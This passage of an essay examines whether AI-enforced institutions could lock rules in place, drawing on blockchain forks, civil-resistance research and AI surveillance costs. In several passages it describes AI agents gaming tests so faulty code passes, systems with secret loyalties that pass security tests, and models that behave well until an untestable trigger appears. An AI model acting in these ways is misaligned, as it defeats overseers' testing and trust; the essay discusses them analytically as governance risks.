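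Buterin's order of ability does return in two places. The first is the founding, when people give the enforcer its goals. The less able party is again writing the rules for the more able one, and a mistake could go unnoticed, as the one in "split" did, although the enforcer would exploit it rather than its subjects. The second is MacAskill's proposal to reload the original AGI from time to time to check its successors. If the successors have spent centuries learning while the original sat in storage, the weaker system would be examining the stronger one.

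## Whose cooperation the rules need

Forks and freezes worked because the people who kept a blockchain running agreed to run it differently, as when Sui's validators stopped processing the Cetus attacker's transactions. They had this power because the rules depended on them, meaning that enforcement would have stopped if they had withdrawn. Often rules depend on a group as a whole but not on any single member. Ethereum, for example, would keep running if one validator left but would stop if all of them did.

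If an AI-enforced institution did not need any group's help, nobody could reopen its rules by refusing to help. Blockchain cases whose outcome depended on such a refusal would then be poor evidence about that institution.

### Rulers and their guards

Political writers noticed this dependence long before computers. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he mainly meant the beliefs that a government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He thought even the worst tyrannies depended on opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

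Hume thought that even fear could not support a government alone. A ruler's own bodily strength doesn't reach far, and any further power he has rests "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others". A guard who obeys out of fear must believe that the other guards will keep obeying and would punish him if he didn't.

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* provides some statistical evidence on what happens when guards stop obeying. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not for routine individual desertions. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, defections "more than quadruple the chances of campaign success". If that figure is a ratio of odds, as is usual for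 the kind of regression they ran, defections would raise a 25% chance of success to about 60%, leaving partial successes aside.

Large-scale defections by security forces occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the other nonviolent successes, civilians or officials may have withdrawn their support instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A regime usually depends on several groups, and losing any one of them may be enough to bring it down.

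It's harder to say how much of this is cause and effect. The data include defections right up to the end of a campaign, and soldiers may change sides because they can see that the regime is about to fall. The wider research is also disputed. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, prominently claimed that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-examined the book and concluded that the data give no clear basis for that claim. It also found that some results had been misreported. The book's web page now carries an erratum and corrected tables from April 2026, and the publications list in Chenoweth's *Data Projects* includes an August 2026 working paper by Chenoweth and Stephan titled *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly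 Strong*. But this dispute is about whether protesters do better without violence, and a regime could depend on its soldiers even if protesters don't.

Soldiers can also weaken a regime without joining a rebellion. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count shirking as a form of defection and report that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separate the forms and find that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. This may help explain why the 2008 article, which used a single measure of defection, found no significant effect of nonviolent methods.

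Rulers know about this dependence and try to reduce it. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* (2022) notes that close supporters bring down most dictators. It argues that protesters are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising when security forces have personal ties to the ruler, and that such forces are more likely to repress one that does start. Such forces are the nearest human precedent for an AI enforcer. The ruler picks them for their loyalty, which makes refusal less likely, but they are still people who can change their minds.

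### Why operators follow a chain's rules

A blockchain's operators have no officers to obey and mostly act for money. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) mathematically models miners who care only about money. Each miner chooses which existing block to build on and earns a reward in that chain's currency. The reward has value only if other miners keep building on the same chain. Miners also can't sell it immediately, because Bitcoin makes them wait 100 blocks before spending it. Each miner therefore wants to be on the chain that the others will use later.

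This model has several equilibria, or situations in which nobody can do better by acting differently alone. In one, everyone extends the longest chain, as Bitcoin's inventor intended. In another, some arbitrary signal leads all the miners to expect that everyone else will abandon the last few blocks, so each does best to abandon them too, even though some lose rewards. When a new version of the software comes out, everybody refusing it is an equilibrium, and so is everybody adopting it. Miners can all adopt the new version even if every one of them would have preferred the old one.

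On this account, a blockchain's rules hold because operators expect each other to keep them. Attempts to entrench the rules further in software also depend on the operators. Bitcoin's main program contains checkpoints, which are identifiers of old blocks, and rejects any fork that starts before them, but Biais and colleagues note that this works only while miners leave the checkpoints in.

An accident on Bitcoin in March 2013 shows how expectations work in practice. Some miners had upgraded from version 0.7 of the software to 0.8. Because of a bug, computers running 0.7 rejected a block that 0.8 accepted, and the chain split. The 0.8 branch was longer and had most of the computing power, so by Bitcoin's usual rule it should have won. But some developers in the online discussion favoured 0.7, because choosing 0.8 would have amounted to a hard fork. BTC Guild, one of the largest mining pools,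 wrote that it could restore 0.7's majority "single handedly" and asked for confirmation that people wanted this.

BTC Guild then moved back to 0.7 and gave up the rewards it had earned on the other branch. Everyone else followed. The episode lasted eight hours and wiped out more than 24 blocks, and bitcoin's price fell by about a quarter during it. BTC Guild may have made a sacrifice for the network, but it may also have expected 0.7 to win anyway, in which case moving early lost it the least money.

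Support from operators is not always enough to change the rules. In May 2017 most of Bitcoin's mining pools agreed to a plan called SegWit2x, which included a hard fork in November to double the size of blocks. Bitcoin's core developers opposed the fork, and its backers abandoned it. In the model of Biais and colleagues, a coin's value depends on how many miners work on its chain. The model leaves out the people who buy the coin. Biais and colleagues report that in May 2018 Ethereum Classic had about 3.5% of Ethereum's computing power and that its coin traded at about 3% of the price of ether. These figures fit their model, but they are equally consistent with miners following the buyers. Either way, the rules depend on people. Proof of stake doesn't change this, because validators also earn rewards only when others accept the blocks they choose.

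### A rule change among five operators

A rule can change even when nobody's preferences do. Suppose five operators must each choose between an old chain and a new one with a changed rule. In the payoffs Biais and colleagues give for five miners, a block is worth nothing on a chain with only one miner, 1.2 on a chain with two, 1.8 with three, and 3 with four or five. If everyone chooses once, at the same time, one operator's options look like this.

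| Other operators who switch | Reward on the new chain | Reward on the old chain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Stay |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 | Stay |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Either |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | Switch |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Switch |

An operator who expects at most one of the others to switch should stay, and one who expects three or four to switch should join them. Operators are rarely certain, so suppose each believes that the others will switch independently, all with the same probability. If that probability is 40%, staying earns 2.23 on average and switching earns 1.57. At 60%, staying earns 1.57 and switching earns 2.23. The change succeeds once operators think each of the others is more likely than not to adopt it. The 2016 poll of ether holders settled the default in a widely used program, which probably helped by giving each operator a reason to expect the others to switch.

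Operators who dislike the new rule may still switch to it. One who values rewards under the old rule at one and a half times their price would switch when three others did, since 1.2 × 1.5 is only 1.8. Someone who valued them at more than two and a half times their price would stay as long as one other person did. Two such people could keep the old chain going, much as a minority did with Ethereum Classic. In the full model, miners who have already earned a lot on the old chain have another reason to stay, because they don't want its currency to lose value.

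A penalty for switching helps protect the old rule only if it is large. With a penalty of 1, an operator who switches when three others do still earns 2, against 1.2 for staying. To deter an operator who expects all four of the others to switch, the penalty must be more than 3. But if the operators themselves are supposed to impose it, nobody is left to do so after those four have switched, which is the problem Hume saw with fear.

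### The same choice under an AI enforcer

Now suppose that an AI enforcer runs the system without these five people's help and punishes anyone who tries to change the rule. Following the old rule earns 3 no matter what the others do. Acting on the new rule earns nothing, because that rule does not take effect however many people support it, and the enforcer imposes a penalty of, say, 1. Each person's choice is now between 3 and −1 in every row of the table.

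The reward for switching no longer rises as more people switch, and the reward for staying no longer falls. Each person's best choice is therefore to stay, whatever they expect the others to do, and there is no longer an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the new rule. People would stay even without the penalty, because they would get 3 for staying and 0 for switching. Penalties matter more against people who attack the enforcer or who value protest for its own sake. Here the enforcer has an advantage that Hume's emperor lacked, since it can punish five people as easily as one and needs no human guards to do it.

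Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same argument about states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide coups and revolutions into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters of the state, such as the army, led the rebellion or stood by when they could have stopped it. In the second, the rebels won even though the state's supporters consistently opposed them. If AI systems aligned with the institution's goal took over every critical function, no human supporters would be left to launch or permit a coup. Rebellions of the second kind would remain possible in principle, but a large enough difference in power would make them hopeless.

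Strikes would fail for the same reason. The AI systems would command the army, gather intelligence, and produce the energy and goods that the institution needs. According to Finnveden and colleagues, people outside the institution could no longer do it significant harm by inaction. They would have to take harmful action, which is much easier to watch for. Such an institution would have less reason than past dictatorships to control what people think, because its survival would not depend on their opinion.

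The conclusion depends on the assumption that the enforcer needs nobody, and it can fail if that assumption is only nearly true. Suppose the enforcer cannot run without at least two of the five people. If four refuse to work, the old system stops whatever the fifth does, so the fifth does best to refuse too. Everyone refusing is therefore an equilibrium again. It is harder to reach than before, because a person who expects even one of the others to keep working has no reason to risk the penalty, but people have sometimes coordinated under less promising conditions.

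### Power without supporters in the nearer term

Two works from 2025 apply this reasoning to the next few years or decades, without assuming an institution that dominates the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that seizing a country has so far required the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. They describe three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Heads of governments or armies could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. People inside an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties that would pass security tests and act on those loyalties after an army deployed them. A small group could keep the strongest capabilities, for instance in cyberattack or strategic planning, for itself.

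In these scenarios the AI systems are loyal to a person, whereas MacAskill's AGI is loyal to a constitution. A person can die or change their mind, so such a regime need not last especially long. But it too would no longer depend on other people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other things, that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside experts audit them for hidden loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful ones. With these measures, a would-be ruler would again need the cooperation of somebody who could refuse.

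*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence even if nobody plots to take it from them. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems replace people in each of these roles because they are cheaper or better, there will be less pressure to take account of what people want. Changes in different areas can also reinforce each other, for example when firms that employ few people use their wealth to influence the state.

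This argument is less tidy than the one in *AGI and Lock-in* and harder to test. It describes a tendency, which people who still had votes and property might resist. But it means that people could lose the power to withhold their cooperation before anyone had designed an AI enforcer or decided which rules it should uphold. A strike, for example, would fail because few employers needed the strikers.

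### Chips, electricity and repairs

An AI enforcer would run on machines that people currently build, power and repair. People who refused to do this work would have leverage over the enforcer only if they could keep refusing until its reserves ran out, and only if it could not replace them before then.

A refusal to work would take effect soonest in the electricity supply. Data centres usually have backup generators, but typically with fuel for several hours to a few days. Crews at power stations and on the grid could therefore stop an unprepared system within a week, although on a shared grid they would also cut off hospitals and their own homes. Founders who expected this would prepare for it. The nuclear power or stored energy that Finnveden and colleagues would use to survive a loss of sunlight would also protect against a strike. A typical nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between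 refuellings, though today it needs human staff throughout.

Technicians who replace failed parts have a slower kind of power. A large data centre loses components all the time, but losing a few seldom stops it, and an institution with copies of its systems in many places could shift the work elsewhere. A boycott by technicians would probably take months to become serious, and by then the institution might have found other people or robots to do the work. The AGI that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes has to be capable of such physical repairs, a requirement that is easy to overlook.

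Chip makers are the hardest group to replace. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. If any of these companies refused to cooperate, existing chips would still run, probably for years, so a refusal would do the most damage while the institution was still growing. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that the chips in existence when they wrote could run at most a few million AI systems with the computing power of a human brain. To outnumber its possible opponents with loyal machines, an institution would first need chip makers' cooperation for a long time.

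The researchers needed to make the enforcer trustworthy would have the most leverage if they withheld their cooperation. Their refusal would take effect immediately, because there is no reliable enforcer without their work. It would remain effective for as long as nobody else knew how to do the job. Once the system is running, they matter much less, unless it needs them to retrain it.

So people would have the most power over an AI enforcer at the beginning, and that power could then shrink to nothing, at a rate that depends mostly on robotics and on how much the founders had stored. When Ethereum's operators refuse to cooperate, their refusal takes effect with the next block, but these groups would have to keep refusing for days, months or years, against an institution that could anticipate the problem.

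### Whether the enforcers themselves would cooperate

An institution enforced by AI still depends on its enforcers, as an emperor depended on his guards, and their cooperation is called alignment. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned even if it makes mistakes, as long as these are accidents and never attempts to undermine the institution. They think that stable rules require solving only a relatively simple version of the alignment problem. The systems need only be about as capable as people, their values can differ a little from the founders', and they can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid faster but less reliable rivals.

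Current systems would not meet even this standard. AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks, for example by changing the tests meant to check a program so that a faulty program passes.

An enforcer can fail its institution by cheating, without rebelling against it. For example, it could record a dispute as settled without looking into it. If it handled a million cases a day and did this in just 1% of them, it would cheat 10,000 times a day.

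Whether a low failure rate is low enough depends on whether the systems tend to fail together. If five systems judge a case and each cheats independently 1% of the time, a majority will cheat together about once in 100,000 cases. If all five are copies with a flaw triggered by the same cases, they will cheat together 1% of the time, about 1,000 times as often. Human guards have different upbringings, friends and grievances, so a ruler can usually find some who stay loyal when others waver. Copies of one AI system might all stay loyal or all fail at once. The majority votes that Finnveden and colleagues propose would help against random faults, but much less against a flaw that all the systems got from the same training.

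Testing has a related limit, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. A system could behave well in every test and misbehave only in a situation that its testers could not produce. For example, it could wait until it saw the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but practically impossible for testers to find and include in a simulation. One remedy they propose is to put a system under supervision whenever something unprecedented of this kind turns up.

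If alignment fails, the rules of an AI-enforced institution might well come to an end, but this would not give people an escape route. AI enforcers that withdrew their support from a constitution would decide what replaced it, as Ethereum's operators did when they withdrew theirs from one version of the ledger.

### How fast dependence could end

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give a reason to doubt that any of this will happen quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is more slowly than its capabilities improve. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a system that passes the bar exam cannot necessarily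 do a lawyer's job. Governing a country or commanding an army is even less like sitting an exam. If they are right, states will still need large numbers of people for a good while after AI systems can pass any exam those people could.

One reply is that this describes a transition, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* is about what becomes possible after it. Slow adoption would delay an institution that runs without people, but that is no reason to think one could never exist, and a delay of fifty years makes little difference to an argument about millions of years. The founders could also replace their human staff gradually, over several decades.

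The reply is correct as far as it goes, but a long transition matters more than it implies, because during that time people can still refuse and can see what they are helping to build. Organisations might also change at very different speeds. A government that badly wanted loyal enforcers could automate its police and army well before its hospitals and schools, and on Hume's account police and soldiers are the supporters who matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about organisations would apply there too, because armies also have habits, rivalries and officers who like commanding soldiers.

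During the transition, the founders would ask human soldiers and officials to help install their own replacements. These people would have an obvious reason to refuse and, until the work was finished, the power to do so. But a soldier who refused alone would only lose the job a little earlier, so each would want to know what the others would do, like an operator deciding whether to join a fork.

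## What the enforcer can observe

The people who wanted to override blockchain programs argued about it in public for weeks, without danger from the programs, which had no access to what they wrote. An AI enforcer could read all of such a debate, so people discussing whether to override it could face the same risk as a soldier who asks others whether they will refuse an order and is heard by the wrong person.

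### What a smart contract can check

A smart contract can read only the ledger and whatever somebody submits in a transaction. It can check a signature or a balance, because every operator holds the same records and gets the same answer. It can't look up an election result or a share price, because operators who fetched the fact separately might get different answers and then be unable to agree on the next block. Somebody therefore has to put the fact into the ledger, and a service that does this is called an oracle. The contract depends on the oracle being accurate, because it acts on the report whether or not it is true. This is known as the oracle problem.

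In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used this weakness to take about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. He opened two accounts and used them to take opposite sides of a very large bet on the price of MNGO, a thinly traded token. Then he bought MNGO on the exchanges whose prices Mango's oracle reported. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour, giving the account that had bet on a rise an enormous paper profit. Mango's program accepted the profit as security and lent him most of what other users had deposited. When he stopped buying, the price collapsed and the security became nearly worthless. The Tectonic theft of August 2026 followed a similar pattern.

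The price reports were accurate, because MNGO really was trading at those prices. But the program could not detect that one man was behind the rise. Developers can make this trick more expensive by averaging prices over several hours or taking them from more exchanges, but the program still acts on a price without being able to examine what produced it. An AI enforcer could compare the two accounts, see who was buying, and perhaps read the trader's messages.

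### Campaigns in plain sight

The limits on what the DAO's program could observe also protected reformers. Between the theft of 17 June 2016 and the fork of 20 July, Ethereum's developers published their plans on blogs and announced the exact block at which they would move the ether. The program ran as if nobody had objected. Votes in the poll of ether holders were transactions on the same ledger, but they had no effect on the program because nothing in its code referred to them. A program that could read the plans and act on them would have had 33 days to put the ether out of reach.

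Publicity also helped the campaigners find each other. Each operator needed to know what the others intended, and the open argument and poll gave them some idea. Publicity didn't guarantee success, since the owners of the Parity wallets campaigned just as openly and lost. But people who have to campaign in secret lose this source of information, and a change that most of them want can then fail even if nobody is arrested.

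Existing AI systems can already read much of what a campaign like that produces. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in March 2026 that mass surveillance had been impractical because no agency had the staff to watch every camera feed, cross-reference every transaction and read every message, and that AI removes this limit. The Argument, an online magazine, points out that language models also interpret what they collect. A language model can find a post that proposes a fork without using the word "fork", which a keyword search for that word would miss.

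Chinese institutions are working on systems of this kind. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for software that takes in official reports and data from cameras and sound sensors, and alerts the police when a protest or strike starts to form. If it misses one, it goes back over the recordings to improve. According to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the firm Geedge Networks is developing tools that estimate a person's "political risk" from internet, location and phone records before that person has done anything in public. A patent or a product in development doesn't show that the method works, but both show that somebody wants the kind of perception an AI enforcer would have.

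### One watcher per person

How much an institution could watch depends partly on the price of computing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme policy in which an aligned AGI constantly watches each person. Under their assumption about AGI, this would work at least as well as having a loyal human do the watching.

They put the hardware at about $10 an hour, the 2022 price of renting eight A100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. They think these chips, which together perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, probably compute about as much as a human brain or more. Running them for a year, or 8,760 hours, costs $87,600 per person.

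In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the same eight chips at $11.80 an hour for short reservations. This doesn't show that the price rose, because Finnveden and colleagues don't state which rental plan they used, and prices for the different plans have moved in opposite directions. Amazon cut its on-demand price for A100 machines by up to a third in June 2025 (AWS, *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025), then raised its rates for reserved machines (InfoQ, 2026).

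Newer chips make a fairer comparison. About two and a half H100s, or slightly more than one B200, match the speed of eight A100s, according to Nvidia's specifications. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed H100 rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.

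| Hardware for one watcher | Price per hour | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10.00 | $87,600 |
| Eight A100s, reserved, August 2026 | $11.80 | $103,400 |
| Two and a half H100s, completed rentals, October 2026 | $6.85 | $60,000 |
| Two and a half H100s, advertised, October 2026 | $8.83 | $77,300 |
| One B200, November 2026 | $9.52 | $83,400 |

Finnveden and colleagues cite historical declines in the price of computing by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, computing that cost $10 in 2022 would cost about $1 to $5 by late 2026, which is less than any figure in the table.

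World output is roughly $14,000 per person a year, so even at $60,000 each, a watcher for every person would cost more than four times what the world produces. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 430 for the total to be 1% of output. If output stayed the same, that would take about 11 years at the fastest historical rate and 34 at the slowest. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make prices fall faster and the world much richer. Their conclusion that universal surveillance would take only a small share of productive capacity is plausible for an institution founded some decades from now, but not for one renting chips today.

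These figures depend heavily on the estimate for the brain, which comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance. If so, a single H100, at about $24,000 a year, might be enough. If matching the brain takes a hundred times more operations, the cost rises a hundredfold. The cost figures also assume that the software uses the hardware as well as a brain uses its own, that the chips run at their rated speed, and that ordering billions of them would not raise their price. Cameras and microphones are not included.

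Surveillance by AI that is much less capable than a human watcher is already much cheaper. Patel notes that the United States has about 100 million security cameras and that good open models cost 10 cents per million tokens, the units of text or image data for which AI companies charge. If a model looked at one picture from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a picture, it would cost about $315 per camera a year, or $32 billion in total, roughly a third of what the country spends on its intelligence services. Such a model could find a crowd or follow a car, but it would probably miss a plan carried out in small, innocent-looking steps.

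### What needs watching

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone. They say it would have to control military power, departure from its territory, and possibly the spread of some ideas. They are less sure of this list than of the claim that total surveillance is possible.

Anyone who tried to match a dominant institution's forces would need to build so much that the institution could hardly fail to notice. Destroying an institution with copies in many places would take a worldwide attack. Preventing such an attack might require extensive surveillance, but any civilisation that wanted to survive would face the same problem. The main uncertainty is computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a world with one centre of power. People who settled beyond the institution's reach could also build a rival there, unless the institution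 had already claimed everywhere they could go.

The enforcer may not need to monitor ideas, because an institution that does not depend on public opinion has little reason to censor them. It might have a reason if its enforcers would stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, or if it depended on keeping some technology out of use, such as an AI system more capable than its own. A more capable system is hard to monitor because the watcher may not understand the purpose of its actions. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the institution might have to prohibit AI systems superior to its own.

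On this account, most reform campaigns would be safe, since petitions involve neither weapons nor spaceships. Unfortunately, they would be safe because they could not threaten the institution. In 2016, by contrast, the campaign itself endangered The DAO's rules.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that imperfect watchers would be enough, because a serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many steps, each of which might give it away. If the watchers have only a 20% chance of noticing each step, a 20-step plan goes undetected about 1% of the time. But if all the watchers shared a blind spot, plotters who found it could use it for every step.

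False alarms are a more familiar objection to mass surveillance. Suppose that 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting something dangerous, and that in a year the watchers flag 99% of them along with one in every thousand innocent people. That makes about 800 false alarms for each plotter flagged, which would overwhelm a human police force. But if an AI system spent 24 hours on each case, at the October price of $6.85 an hour, reviewing all 8 million false alarms would cost about $1.3 billion. The objection is weaker against AI enforcers, provided they review a case before they act on it.

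### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is some evidence on whether better perception already reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 purchase contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition firms. It found that when unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

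This makes the effect of the technology hard to measure. If police buy it where they expect trouble, a simple comparison might suggest that it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to pick, from 18 weather variables and their combinations, those that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

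The technology weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of the technology, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The estimate is not very precise, with two of its four versions significant only at the 10% level. Cameras and facial recognition bought together cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which is evidence against the explanation that prefectures with more of the technology were simply better governed.

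The one-quarter reduction applies only to weather-driven unrest. In average weather, a larger stock of the technology made almost no difference, so it seems to have limited flare-ups more than it lowered the usual level of unrest. Beraja and colleagues explicitly don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards needing fewer people's cooperation.

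A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres and may have moved some of them slightly further away. The paper's explanation is that a visible camera makes people nearby cautious, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows. Because this is an association between cities, it is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison using weather, but both studies suggest that identifying people matters much more than recording them.

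Neither study can show what far more capable systems would do. Facial recognition in the 2010s could identify people by their faces, but it couldn't follow an argument or predict what a group would do next, and human officers still had to decide whom to visit. The effect might grow steadily as systems improve, or level off once opponents adapt. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* argues that the political effects of AI depend heavily on existing institutions, civil society and how people adopt it. The studies also count protests, which frighten a government that depends on its people. A dominant institution would care more about secret weapons programmes, on which the studies have no data.

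### Hiding from the enforcer and misleading it

Better perception would close fewer escape routes if people could still hide their plans from an AI enforcer, most obviously by encrypting their messages. Strong encryption might well withstand a far more capable AI, because breaking it without the key takes an impossible amount of computation unless a mathematical shortcut exists. But it protects a message only while it travels between devices. A camera can film the screen, software can copy the text before encrypting it, and records of who writes to whom often remain. A dominant institution could also ban devices it does not control.

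Surveillance most threatens the escape routes that depend on mass agreement. Two people can plan to exploit a flaw without telling anyone else, but a fork needs thousands of operators. Even if the organisers encrypt every invitation, any recipient might report them.

People could also try to deceive the enforcer. It too would depend on reports, from cameras, microphones and records, so the oracle problem would return in a milder form. Mango's program relied on one kind of number, and changing that number was enough. An enforcer with many independent sources could notice that a forged video contradicted phone records and electricity use. A deceiver would have to make all of these agree, which is hard for an outsider but easier for one of the institution's own AI systems, if that system were misaligned and managed the records. (Arguments written to mislead an AI judge are a separate danger,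 since they can work even when every fact is correct.)

A cruder method is to flood the watchers with false leads. The 2016 plan to freeze the stolen ether failed because an attacker could have sent miners transactions that were easy to produce but took a lot of computation to check. Similarly, opponents of an AI enforcer might all buy the same suspicious chemical on the same day. But miners would have had to process the transactions without payment, whereas an institution could delay the sales or charge the buyers for the investigation.

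### Privacy rules and injustice

The founders might also forbid the enforcer to look at some information. Existing privacy law is an unreliable model for this, because lawmakers could count on the government having too few staff to examine all the data it could legally obtain. According to Patel, the US Constitution does not protect data that people have shared with a bank or phone company, and the government may buy such data in bulk without a warrant. AI makes this data far more useful to the government, even if the law stays the same.

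*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a Windows on Theory post by a member of OpenAI's staff, reports that OpenAI's understanding with the Pentagon excludes using its models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing commercially available data. The post argues that how the parties carry out a contract matters more than its wording, and that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach if Edward Snowden had not leaked its documents. An institution without human staff would have no employee who could leak evidence of overreach.

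An AI enforcer aligned with a constitution that protected private conversation would uphold that protection along with the rest, and reformers could rely on it more safely than on an agency's promise. But the same protection would cover the plotters the enforcer was looking for. Founders could narrow this conflict by using AI watchers that report only a short list of dangers, such as work on a biological weapon, and then lose all memory of what they saw. An institution can erase that memory by resetting the AI system to an earlier state, which it can't do with a human spy. The watchers could then observe a campaign to change the constitution without reporting it.

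Knowing about dissent is also not enough to stop it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people, with agents inside many opposition groups, and the regime still fell in 1989 when the people it depended on would not defend it. An AI enforcer would differ from the Stasi more in its ability to act without such people than in what it knew about opposition groups.

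Better perception would also show an enforcer the reasons for dissent, such as an official taking bribes or a rule that ruins the people it was meant to protect. If its constitution required it to prevent these things, it could correct them before anyone needed to escape them. An enforcer that understood the purpose of The DAO's "split" function could have refused the second withdrawal, and there would have been no reason to fork. But protest also gives governments information. Beraja and colleagues mention the argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn things that only local officials know. A government that can get this information from records and sensors has one less reason to tolerate protests, and unless its constitution requires it to act on what it learns, the protesters gain nothing in return.

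## Literal execution and interpretation by purpose

Even an enforcer that has seen everything that happened must decide what its rules require. Under literal execution, it does exactly what the text or program states, whatever the result, as The DAO's program did. Under purposive interpretation, it works out what a rule was for and applies it to serve that purpose. MacAskill's constitutional AGI, which is supposed to understand its constitution, would presumably work this way.

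### Wet and dry code

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who introduced the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, drew a similar distinction in *Wet code and dry* (2008), a post on his blog Unenumerated. Wet code is whatever brains interpret, such as statutes and ordinary contracts, and dry code is whatever computers interpret. Szabo thought computers could make little sense of wet code because nobody had a theory of human meaning good enough to program into them. He expected dry code to take over the functions of wet code very slowly, one narrow ability at a time. Language models have since learned to handle legal texts without such a theory, so an AI enforcer would be a computer that interprets wet code.

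The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why wet code needs interpreting. A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". He thought careful drafting could reduce it but never remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever applies the park rule to a toy car has to weigh a quiet park against children's pleasure in toy cars, which nobody did when the rule was written.

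A case can be hard even when it clearly fits a rule's wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance entering a park that bans vehicles. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked whether such a ban would cover a working army truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it threatens neither quiet nor safety. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy, though they don't notice it in those cases.

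### Agreement about what a program means

Grimmelmann (2019) argues in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* that a program's meaning also depends on a community's agreement, even though dry code seems to have no open texture because a computer gives the same answer every time. The rules of a programming language determine what a program means, and they hold because programmers and users have accepted them. For example, the expression 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7.15 and 1.5 in Python 3.7.1. A blockchain's users can likewise change what every contract on it does by adopting new software.

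The DAO's terms identified the governing program by its address on "the Ethereum blockchain". After the fork of July 2016, two blockchains fitted that description. Investors got their money back on only one of them, and the terms gave no way to choose between the two.

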